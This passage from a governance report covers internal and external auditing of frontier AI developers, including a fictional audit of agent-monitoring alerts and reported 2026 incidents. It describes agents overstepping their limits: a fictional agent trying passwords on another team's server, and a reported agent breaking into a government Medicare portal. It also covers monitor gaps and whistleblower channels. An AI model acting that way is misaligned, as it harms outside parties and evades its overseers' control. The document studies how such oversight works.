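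Gomez and colleagues conclude that a combination gives the best coverage but costs the most overall. Their illustrative plan allows 100 working days to audit tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 for its filters and 80 for incident response. The total is little more than a year's work for one person, and even a team of twenty would be a small expense for a frontier developer. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle than cost.

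### Who should do the work

An in-house team learns how the company really operates, can follow a repair for months, and works within the company's existing security. Outsiders may still see it as the company checking its own work. If the team recruits from the safety team, the new auditors need a waiting period before they examine controls they helped build.

A company can instead outsource the whole internal audit function. An outside firm brings established methods and can start quickly, but it knows less about the company, which must share sensitive information with it. If the firm also sells the company advice or software, it may not want to criticise a good customer. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced function in 2018, then shared the work between employees and outsiders, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

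Co-sourcing is a shared arrangement in which an internal chief audit executive controls the plan and the reports and hires outside specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues think this offers the best balance, although someone has to make clear who is responsible for each finding. Co-sourcing probably suits AI developers, because they need specialists but can keep the most sensitive material with their own employees.

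One of their examples also shows a weakness of co-sourcing. When METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. The committee therefore needs to know what evidence an outside reviewer saw before it can judge how much to rely on the review.

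### How often to audit

In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. But frontier developers make a major release roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so three new models could appear between annual audits.

Auditing everything every quarter would exhaust the staff, who must answer questions and find documents each time. The researchers suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent audits for models and fast-changing controls. Updating the audit plan takes much less work than doing an audit, so they recommend revising it at least quarterly.

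An incident may call for an unscheduled review, which typically takes six to eight weeks. A review that long would have been too slow for OpenAI in July 2026, when it resumed its hacking evaluations three days after the server crash. The committee and the risk team have to make such urgent decisions, and auditors can later examine how they made them.

Software can check some controls every day. For example, it might compare a list of agent runs with the monitoring records each night and report any run without a record. These checks interrupt few people, but engineers have to build and maintain the software, and someone must audit it too.

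### Access to secrets

The Institute of Internal Auditors expects auditors to have unrestricted access to the information they need. AI developers have an unusually good reason to hesitate, because anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could run it without the company's safeguards. The sensitivity of the information varies a lot, however:

| Information | Examples | What auditors lose without it | Security risk |
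|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Policies, organisation charts, board minutes | They can't plan the audit or tell who is responsible | Low |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system descriptions, test methods | They can judge the policy but not the design of the control | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, demonstrations of daily work | They can't tell whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high |
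| Technical | Logs, detailed test results, model weights | They can't confirm that technical controls work | Highest |

Generalists on the team can read the policies while a few specialists examine technical records in a "clean room", a locked-down computer environment from which they cannot copy anything. The company can also limit how long the specialists have access and how much they can look up. OpenAI set such limits when it let Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for signs of scheming.

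If the company still refuses access, the auditors should give only limited assurance, which is weaker than reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance requires enough suitable evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. The report must explain the restriction so that the directors don't take missing evidence as a sign of compliance.

Many audits do not require access to the model's weights. If the company objects that auditors can't see its secrets, the committee should ask which files are too sensitive and who could inspect them safely.

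### Turning a promise into a test

Suppose a company publishes this promise: "We monitor every run of a highly capable agent, and a person reviews every serious alert within 24 hours." The promise and all the names, dates and figures below are fictional.

The auditors first have to settle what the words mean. A manager might call a run "monitored" if software recorded it, even if nothing examined the recording, or call an alert "reviewed" because someone clicked a button. Under the Standards, auditors use management's criteria if these are adequate. Otherwise they work out better ones with the board or senior management. Here they agree on the following before looking at any data:

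- A run is any use of a model above the "high" capability level in the company's safety framework, including internal tests.
- Monitoring means that software checks the agent's actions as they happen.
- An alert is serious if an agent tries to leave its network, use a password nobody gave it or switch off the monitoring.
- A review means that a trained person opens the log and writes down a decision. The 24 hours start when the software raises the alert.

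Next, the auditors examine the design of the control. The company's launch system will not start an agent until the monitor is connected. When the monitor raises a serious alert, it contacts the reviewer on duty, and after 20 hours it contacts that person's manager. The auditors ask whether the company could keep its promise with this design if everything worked. If engineers could bypass the monitor by starting agents with another tool, checking thousands of alerts would be a waste of time until the company closed that route.

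The auditors then gather evidence for January to March 2027. They take the list of runs from the company's computing cluster, because the monitoring team's list would omit any run the monitor missed. The cluster recorded 400,000 runs, and a program finds a monitoring record for each one. Another program checks the times on all 6,000 serious alerts. Staff closed 5,988 within 24 hours and 12 late, so management's dashboard shows 99.8% compliance.

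A program can compare times, but the auditors have to read the logs to find out whether the reviews were genuine. At half an hour each, 6,000 alerts would take 3,000 hours, so they read a sample.

### How many alerts to check

Let *p* be the share of alerts that staff failed to review properly, and *n* the number that the auditors check. The chance that one randomly chosen alert is fine is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* are fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is:

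1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of alerts failed, a sample of 59 gives the auditors a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample they need grows quickly as failures become rarer:

| Share of records that fail | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding a failure | Chance with 20 records | Chance with 59 records | Chance with 299 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 64% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% | 45% | 95% |
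| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 29,956 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3% |

The auditors need a sample size of roughly three divided by the failure rate they want to detect. A sample of twenty can reveal a control that fails often, but will usually miss one that fails 1% of the time.

The committee should choose the failure rate the audit must be able to detect, since the choice depends on how much risk it will accept. Here it chooses 1%, so the auditors check 299 alerts. If they found no failures, they could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1%. Nearly 60 of the 6,000 alerts could still have gone unread.

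Sampling is a poor way to look for very rare failures. With only 6,000 alerts, the auditors couldn't draw a sample of 29,956. If one failure could be catastrophic, the company needs a computer check of every record, or several safeguards that don't depend on one another.

The formula depends on three assumptions, the first of which is random sampling. If managers choose the alerts, or the auditors take them all from one quiet week, the percentages are invalid. Auditors should often also examine the alerts that worry them most, but they can't use those results to estimate the overall failure rate.

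The records must also be complete, because auditors cannot sample an alert that is missing from them. The formula treats each draw as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small share of all the alerts. For 6,000 alerts, the exact sample size needed to detect a 1% failure rate is slightly lower than the formula gives, at about 291.

Finally, the auditors must classify each record correctly. If they recognise only half the failures they see, the chance of detecting a 1% failure rate with 299 records falls from 95% to 78%, and they would need 598 records to get back to 95%. The monitoring software may also have mislabelled serious events as minor. If it raised 90,000 minor alerts and the auditors found no mistakes in a random 299, almost 900 of the 90,000 could still be serious. To look for events the software missed altogether, auditors could run a harmless agent designed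 to break the rules and check whether an alert appears.

### From finding to repair

Of the 299 alerts, 293 had a proper review. For the other six, nobody had opened the log. Reviewers on weekend duty had closed these alerts in batches, all within 24 hours, so the dashboard counted them as successes.

Six failures in 299 is 2%, which suggests about 120 among all 6,000 alerts, though with a sample this size the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 45 to 260. The auditors now know what to look for, so they search the access records for every alert and find 131 that staff closed unread. With the 12 late reviews, the company broke its promise 143 times, or in 2.4% of cases.

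The auditors then read all 131 logs. In 130 cases the agent had done nothing harmful. In the remaining case, it had tried three passwords on another team's server before its run ended. The passwords failed, but nobody at the company knew about the attempt until the audit.

Auditors rate a finding by how likely the problem is to cause harm and how bad the harm could be. On a scale of low, medium, high and critical, they rate this one high because the company could miss a real escape attempt on any weekend. They don't rate it critical, because no agent got through and managers can stop the batch closures immediately.

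They also look for the cause. The weekend reviewer had too many alerts, and the software had a button for closing them in bulk. Telling staff to be more careful would not fix either problem.

Management accepts the facts but asks for a medium rating since almost all the unread alerts were harmless. The auditors keep the high rating because the reviewers couldn't have known which alerts were harmless without reading them. The Institute allows each side to attach a statement, so the committee sees the disagreement and can decide for itself.

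The head of agent operations agrees to remove the batch button by 14 May 2027 and to add a second weekend reviewer by 11 June. The auditors can check these commitments, unlike a reply such as "management will strengthen the review process". Gomez and colleagues' sample finding similarly includes a named owner and a due date beside management's response.

Management promises to act by the repair date. Internal audit then has to confirm that the change worked, which requires new alerts to test. It will take another random sample of 299 from the alerts raised between 12 June and 31 August, and report by 30 September.

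Even a perfect result would not show that 24 hours is fast enough, since an agent could do a lot of damage in that time. That question belongs in an adequacy review, and the auditors should state that they didn't examine it.

### The report the committee should receive

The main text of the audit report needs to state the conclusion, its limits and any decision the committee must make. The Standards require the report to cover the audit's aims and scope, the findings and their importance, any limits on the work, an overall conclusion, and who will fix the problems and by when. The model report below adds management's objection, changes to the draft and a question for the directors.

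| Internal audit report | Monitoring of highly capable agents, January–March 2027 |
|---|---|
| From and to | Chief audit executive to the board safety committee, 7 May 2027 |
| Conclusion | Needs improvement. The company monitored every recorded run but failed to review 143 of 6,000 serious alerts as promised (2.4%). Management's dashboard showed 0.2%. |
| Assurance | Reasonable on whether staff reviewed serious alerts on time. Limited on whether the software missed serious events or marked them as minor. |
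| Work done | Auditors matched 400,000 runs with monitoring records, checked the times and access records of all 6,000 serious alerts, and read 299 random logs and all 131 unread ones. |
| Finding | High severity. Weekend staff closed 131 alerts without opening the logs. One showed an agent trying passwords on another team's server. Auditors found no resulting harm. |
| Cause | Too few weekend reviewers, and a button that closes alerts in batches. |
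| Management's reply | Accepts the facts. Considers the severity medium because 130 of the 131 alerts were harmless. |
| Repairs and owner | Remove the button by 14 May. Add a second weekend reviewer by 11 June. Owner: head of agent operations. |
| Retest | A random 299 alerts from 12 June to 31 August. Results by 30 September. |
| Limits | Auditors did not assess whether 24 hours is fast enough. A clean sample of 299 minor alerts could still leave almost 900 serious ones among 90,000. |
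| Changes since the first draft | Auditors corrected one date. They changed no findings or ratings. |
| Earlier findings still open | One, 45 days overdue: staff who changed teams kept access to agent logs. |
| Decision for the committee | Should the company stop weekend runs of highly capable agents until the second reviewer starts? |

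## Judging what an internal audit report leaves out

The model report included the 131 unread alerts, management's objection and the limits of the auditors' work. Auditors under pressure could have written a shorter report that gave only the 99.8% on-time rate. Every sentence would have been true, and the directors would have had no way to tell that something was missing. To judge how far to rely on a report, directors need to know how a self-audit can miss a serious problem, or find one that is never reported to them.

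### Why a company should audit itself anyway

The main advantage of self-audit is access. Gomez and colleagues argue that unrestricted access lets internal auditors check more deeply and continuously than most outsiders can. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI let in two outside research organisations for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has promised staff from METR "employee-like access", but Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the deal excludes its models' architectures, or internal designs, because they could leak. Anthropic could show these designs to its own auditors.

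Internal auditors can also start sooner than outside ones. Altman endorsed outside evaluators on 12 September 2026, and on 9 October OpenAI was still "actively finalizing contracts" with them, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. An internal auditor could have spent those four weeks reading logs. Engineers may also tell a colleague things they would keep from an outsider who might later work for a competitor.

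Insiders also know where to look. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The agency apparently did not know until OpenAI wrote to it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A developer would be very unlikely to let an outside firm search that much secret material.

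A company that relied only on outsiders would therefore miss a lot. Being insiders gives the auditors these advantages, but it also causes most of their weaknesses.

### Management shapes the scope

An executive can usually prevent an audit without forbidding it, by saying that the team is reorganising, that the lawyers are already looking into the matter, or that next quarter would be better. The auditors then turn to a less important subject and audit that thoroughly instead.

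Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors' research foundation published in 2015. Of these executives, 49% said that somebody had at some point told them not to audit a high-risk area. Almost a third said they had been ordered to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or punish someone. These figures cover whole careers and come from people who chose to answer, so they don't show how often audit executives receive such instructions in a typical year.

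OpenAI has faced similar complaints. A former safety employee writes in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that the company limited the scope of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He also mentions an allegation, which OpenAI disputes, that it pressured employees to limit their investigation of another incident.

Directors should worry if the company's most serious risks keep getting pushed to next year's audit plan. Before they read the plan, they could list the ten worst things the company's models might do and see how many the plan covers. They could also reserve a fifth of the audit team's time for subjects the directors choose, and ask the chief audit executive to name anyone who asks to delay an audit.

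### Auditors get their data from the people they audit

To check a control, an auditor usually asks the engineers who run it for records. An engineer may write a search that leaves out the one system where the control failed, often without realising it. Some records may also never have been kept, because monitoring software stores only what its designers expected to need.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to discover two agent incidents that it rated "critical". An auditor who checked the company's list of known incidents before then could have found every file in order, because neither incident was on the list yet.

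Auditors are in a weak position if they receive screenshots and spreadsheets instead of access to the systems themselves. They are also in a weak position if their totals always match management's, since two honest counts of a messy system usually differ a little. The remedy is to let auditors read the original logs without asking anyone. They should also look for evidence that management did not create. For example, DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that independent security researchers told the New York Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their warnings about flaws in its systems. A spokesperson said the company had acted on them immediately. An auditor could settle the matter by tracing when somebody read each outside warning from the past year and what they did about it.

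### Auditors' careers depend on management

A charter can protect the chief audit executive from dismissal, but it does little for the other auditors. An auditor with a technical background may hope to join the safety team in two years and will not want to embarrass its manager. If she also owns $1 million of the company's shares, a finding that delays an important model could reduce their value by more than her annual salary.

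Internal auditors find it even harder to criticise a top executive. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. An auditor who found a test network unsafe might therefore have to tell the directors that the president had approved it.

A committee should be suspicious if auditors often move to jobs under the managers they audited, or if the audit team has never given a senior executive a bad rating. It could require auditors to wait a year before such moves and have its chair interview every auditor who leaves. It could also pay auditors in cash, although the company would then have to offer very high salaries to compete with what engineers earn in shares.

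Saving money on internal auditors' salaries would be a mistake. In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016), Lawrence Abbott, Brian Daugherty, Susan Parker and Gary Peters used a survey of chief internal auditors at nearly 200 large American companies and found fewer signs of profit manipulation where internal auditors were both competent and independent of management. Either quality alone made little difference. Competent auditors who answer to management may keep quiet about the problems they find, and independent auditors who lack the skill may not find any. The study covers financial accounts and shows a correlation, but the same reasoning should apply to an AI developer. Moving loyal safety engineers into internal audit would provide competence without independence, while hiring independent accountants would provide independence without competence in AI safety.

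### Findings get softer on the way up

Suppose an auditor writes: "Engineers ran 40 hacking tests without proving that the network was sealed, which broke the company's safety framework." The engineers' manager replies that the network probably was sealed, so the next draft reads: "Proof of sealing was unavailable for 40 tests." An executive thinks the number will alarm people, so the final report recommends "improving documentation of network controls". Each version is defensible, but directors who would stop the tests after reading the first would see no reason to act after reading the last.

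In Miller and Rittenberg's survey, 55% of chief audit executives said that somebody had directed them to omit or change an important finding at least once. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* (2016), which used the Institute's 2015 worldwide survey of auditors of all ranks, put the figure at about a quarter. The chief audit executives may have reported more pressure because they negotiate the final wording with senior managers. Neither figure measures how many auditors gave in.

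Directors can often tell from the language that a report has been softened. It leaves out numbers, doesn't say who did what, and rates most findings "medium". The committee can deal with much of this by getting the first draft and a list of changes, as the previous section suggested. It could also invite the auditor who did the fieldwork to present the findings, since that person knows what the first draft contained. Every few months, the chair could choose one audit at random and read its whole file, including the emails about wording.

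### Compliance is easier to check than adequacy

An auditor can measure compliance with a safety framework by counting how often staff followed it, but there is no such standard for judging whether the framework is good enough. If an auditor thinks a danger threshold is too high, the head of safety can reply that the auditor isn't a specialist, and the finding becomes a difference of opinion.

An internal audit report can be full of percentages and contain no information about harm. If an incident happens and nobody broke a rule, the rules were inadequate. After every such incident, the committee should ask for a review of the rules by people who didn't help write them. It could also require every compliance report to assess, for each rule, whether the harm could still have happened if everybody had followed it perfectly.

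### The case against Wells Fargo's chief auditor

The American bank Wells Fargo had an established internal audit department, and its chief auditor, David Julian, had direct access to the board. For years, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts, possibly millions, without customers' permission. The scandal became national news in September 2016.

According to the investigation that the bank's independent directors published in 2017, the auditors had generally found that the controls for catching this misconduct were effective, but they had not tried to establish why so many employees were doing it. Such controls can work as designed, with the bank catching and dismissing dishonest employees, while others keep cheating because of the sales targets.

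In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, brought charges against Julian, accusing him of failing to plan audits that would have uncovered the misconduct and failing to escalate the problem. He contested the charges. In January 2025 the regulator ordered him to pay $7 million and restricted his future conduct in banking, but did not ban him from the industry. It fined one of his senior colleagues, Paul McLinko, $1.5 million. Federal appeals courts can review such orders.

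The case gives auditors a good reason to pass on bad news, but it was a slow deterrent because the final order came more than eight years after the scandal broke. Fear of a fine can also make reports worse, because auditors may protect themselves by listing every small defect and bury the serious one. The regulator could act only because banking law gives it power over individuals who work at banks. The Accord gives nobody similar power over an AI company's chief audit executive, so the committee would have to hold that person accountable on its own.

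### Methods for auditing AI safety are immature

An auditor of AI safety may be able to confirm that engineers ran a test for deception as planned, but not whether the test measures deception. Accountants, by contrast, have had generations to agree on what counts as revenue. Schuett wrote that methods for internal audits of frontier AI did not yet exist, that existing methods for auditing computer systems were insufficient, and that new ones might quickly become outdated. Audit results for a model also go out of date quickly.

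Directors should be more cautious when a report gives a confident conclusion without an error rate or an expiry date. Auditors could state which events would make their conclusion invalid, such as a new version of the model or giving it access to the web. A committee with enough money could also have two teams audit the same control separately. If the teams gave it different ratings from the same evidence, the committee would learn that the rating depends on who does the audit.

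### Audit as a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations respond to demands for accountability by building systems that are easy to audit. Auditors then examine those systems instead of the work itself, and their approval reassures outsiders whether or not the work has improved. In a footnote, Schuett summarises this concern as organisations caring more about being seen to be audited than about the substance of the audit. He also argues that the first developer with an internal audit function would get most of the publicity benefits, and publicity is the kind of motive that worried Power.

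A company could easily satisfy the Accord without real scrutiny. It could announce a team, an auditor and a committee, then hold meetings where they simply praise one another's work.

Defenders of auditing can reply that Power described a tendency and did not measure how many audits are empty. Abbott and colleagues found that the quality of internal audit made a difference, which it should not if all internal audit were ritual. Even an audit done as a formality makes people put specific claims in writing. Wells Fargo's auditors had recorded their conclusions, so investigators could later compare them with what had happened.

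As a practical test that both sides could accept, the committee can ask what the company has stopped, delayed or paid for in the past year because of an audit. If the answer is nothing, and serious incidents happened that year, the audits were probably a formality.

### How far a clean report should reassure

A clean report is one with no serious findings. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much it should change the directors' minds. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the company is seriously breaking its own safety rules. Let *d* be the chance that the audit would both catch this and report it to the committee. If the auditors never raise a false alarm, the chance of serious non-compliance after a clean report is:

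*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

If 20 of 100 companies are seriously non-compliant and the audits catch and report half of those, ten companies get a bad report. The other 90 get a clean one, but ten of them, about 11%, are seriously non-compliant. The table gives this percentage for other values.

| Chance of serious non-compliance before the audit | After a clean report, if the audit would catch and report it 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
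|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

With a weak audit, a director who started at 20% should still be at about 18%, so the clean report was nearly worthless.

An audit can be weak even if each part of it looks reasonable. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the audit plan covers the area with the problem, a 70% chance that the auditors then find it, and a 70% chance that the finding reaches the directors with its meaning intact. Multiplying the three gives *d* = 34%, so a report that mentions no serious problem lowers the chance of serious non-compliance only from 20% to 14%.

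A second clean report might not help much either. If each audit had a 50% chance of catching and reporting the problem, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that the problem exists would fall from 11% after the first clean report to about 6% after the second. But it would stay at 11% if the second audit was bound to miss whatever the first missed because management had kept the same area out of scope. Even ten years of clean reports add little to the first if the auditors always examine the same areas.

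The calculation assumes that auditors never report serious non-compliance at a company that is complying. If they sometimes do, a clean report is slightly weaker evidence of compliance, and a bad report no longer proves that anything is seriously wrong.

A committee can only estimate *d*, the share of an AI developer's serious problems that its auditors find. Suppose ten serious problems came to light last year, through customers, journalists, employees or auditors, and the auditors were the first to report three of them. Then *d* was probably no more than about 30%, because the ten do not include problems that nobody has found. Ten is a small sample, but it is a better basis for judgement than the auditors' reputation.

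### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal shows how long bad news can take to travel. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency and turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it hacked in and retrieved public and non-public data. Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament allowed Information Age to reconstruct much of what followed:

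| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

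OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or personal information. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach, mainly because its monitoring failed, and even excellent internal auditors might not have shortened that delay. An honest report to the committee in July could have said that the company knew of no breach in Australia. For 29 days after OpenAI documented the breach, people at the company knew about it but the company did not tell the agency whose website its agent had entered.

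Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and called the response "not good enough". He promised to immediately notify those affected by future breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

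No public record appears to show when OpenAI told its Safety and Security Committee, or either of its boards, about the breach. The directors may have learned of it in August or much later. The committee could publish the date without revealing any secrets. A company that promises outsiders immediate notice should also be willing to promise it to its own directors.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

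In the other episode, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The team was reportedly disbanded at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

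Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, concluded that after the split no single team had a complete view of those risks. The Next Web later added OpenAI's denial to the article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. It also noted that the two accounts agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

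The disagreement is therefore largely about whether "disbanded" is the right word. A director needs to know who puts the separate assessments together. Suppose one leader reports that a model is fairly good at hacking, and another that it can do some AI research unsupervised. Each result might be tolerable alone, but a model with both abilities could be much more dangerous. According to OpenAI, Jain can combine the assessments. But she also runs the work, so the committee would want internal audit to check how she combines them.

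Several senior staff had also recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). After any reorganisation like this, auditors should check that every control and every unfinished repair still has an owner, because a promised repair is easy to forget once the person who promised it has left.

OpenAI's denial doesn't mention its directors. There appears to be no public record of whether the committee approved the change, heard about it beforehand or learned of it from the press. A charter could require management to consult the committee before reorganising any team whose reports the committee relies on.

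### Channels that bypass management

Every finding passes through people with a reason to soften it, so directors need some information that reaches them another way. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano has joined Kolter as a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. Observers mostly see what management has prepared, but an employee with concerns can tell them what management left out.

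California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

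SB 53's reporting channel is a rare case of a law requiring that unfiltered warnings reach an AI company's directors. It could have mattered before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's executives ignored two employees' emailed warnings. Reports made through the channel must eventually reach the directors, even though an executive can receive an email and never pass it on.

The law has gaps, however. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may exclude a product engineer who notices a problem by chance. It defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that copies statistics from a government website would not obviously qualify. Three months is also a long wait, given that the attack on Hugging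 Face lasted three days.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation, but only for reports to certain people. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who explained that California law generally protects employees who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press.

That distinction became important around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them used disappearing messages, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers denied wrongdoing and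 said they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

Balesni had been one of the few employees known to work directly with board members. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that he said he had worked with senior executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to humans. He also said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

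Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. Developers have a legitimate reason to stop leaks of their designs, and Bullock himself doubted that the law should protect disclosures to private groups. But even fair firings could discourage internal reports, because colleagues know only that three people who pushed for more openness lost their jobs. The researchers warned of this effect in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

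A committee in this position could have its own lawyer review the evidence, check whether any of the three had made a protected report, and publish its conclusion without revealing the secrets. For future cases, the charter could require the company to get the committee's agreement before dismissing anyone who has contacted the committee in the past year. SB 53 protects employees' reports to people with authority over them and to certain colleagues who can investigate. A director of OpenAI's foundation may be neither, so a charter's own ban on punishing employees who talk to directors also matters.

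The channel should be simple. Any employee or contractor should be able to write to one address about any safety concern, and only the committee and its staff should be able to read the messages. Somebody should read them every day and call the chair about anything urgent. The committee should also track how many messages arrive. If thousands of people work at the company and nobody writes for six months, they probably don't know about the channel or don't trust it.

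## Appointing an outside auditor

An outside auditor gives the committee another way to learn what management hasn't told it. The auditor's staff don't depend on the managers they examine for promotion, and they may have seen how other developers handle the same problem. People outside the company are also more likely to believe the auditor than an internal team. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too dependent on the company to give the public credible assurance on their own.

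An outside auditor loses much of its advantage over internal audit if both work from the same data. If the company's list of agent tests is incomplete, an outside firm that samples from it will miss the tests left off it, just as internal audit would, however independent the firm is.

A better check is to compare the list with records of computing power, an approach Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. They warn that this is technically difficult and that less thorough audits will have to take the company's word for how it used its computers.

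### Capability, compliance and adequacy

The committee first has to decide what the auditor will judge. It could ask for a compliance review, an adequacy review, or a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do.

The earlier rule requires engineers to prove that a test network is sealed before they test an agent's hacking skills. A capability evaluation might show that the agent can escape from a common type of sealed network in three of 100 trials. A compliance review might show that engineers had the required proof for 96 of 100 tests. An adequacy review would assess whether that proof is sufficient if the agent can sometimes escape anyway.

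The Accord calls for an external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether controls work. Measuring a model's hacking skills doesn't establish that, so hiring a firm only to evaluate capabilities wouldn't keep the promise, even though the word "evaluator" might suggest it would.

An accurate audit can also give a misleading picture of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Auditors may examine the company's best-known product and miss a riskier internal model. Engineers may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. The product that customers use may be well protected while the model's weights are easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company.

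METR (2026) made a similar argument from experience in a June progress report for its supporters. It had recently completed a risk assessment with broader access than before, and could state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It considered periodic assessments of a company much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessments of a single model at release. METR was describing its own work to people who fund it, but the reasoning is sound because a model can cause harm inside the company before anyone plans to release it.

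### Options for a compliance review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) covers the choices a developer faces when it hires an outsider to check whether it follows its safety framework.

One comparison of possible auditors covers six kinds of firm. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had not done compliance reviews when the comparison was written. Security firms can judge defences against hackers, though they may be weaker on how a company makes decisions. AI audit firms mostly examine products built on other companies' models, and management consultancies rarely do this kind of review. Law firms are good at interviewing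 staff, and legal privilege may protect what they find. Privilege could encourage staff to speak openly, but it could also help the company keep a bad report from the public.

No single kind of firm has all the necessary skills, so the researchers favour combinations. The simplest is an accounting firm that hires an evaluation organisation as a subcontractor and remains responsible for the whole review. If the company hires the two separately, each may assume the other has checked a control that neither was clearly assigned.

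The reviewer also needs to turn the framework into criteria it can check. It can grade each promise as written, which takes little work but leaves vague promises open to generous interpretation. It can translate the promises into specific controls and test each one, as the auditors did with the 24-hour rule for alerts in the earlier example. Or it can rate the maturity of each company process on a scale from improvised to excellent, though Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

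They combine the options into three packages:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Policies, organisation charts and board minutes | Also written procedures and staff interviews | Also records of daily operations and technical data |
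| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review happened | Publish the overall result and give a summary to customers, industry bodies and government | Publish the summary and give them detailed results in confidence |
| If the company has broken its rules | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
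| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

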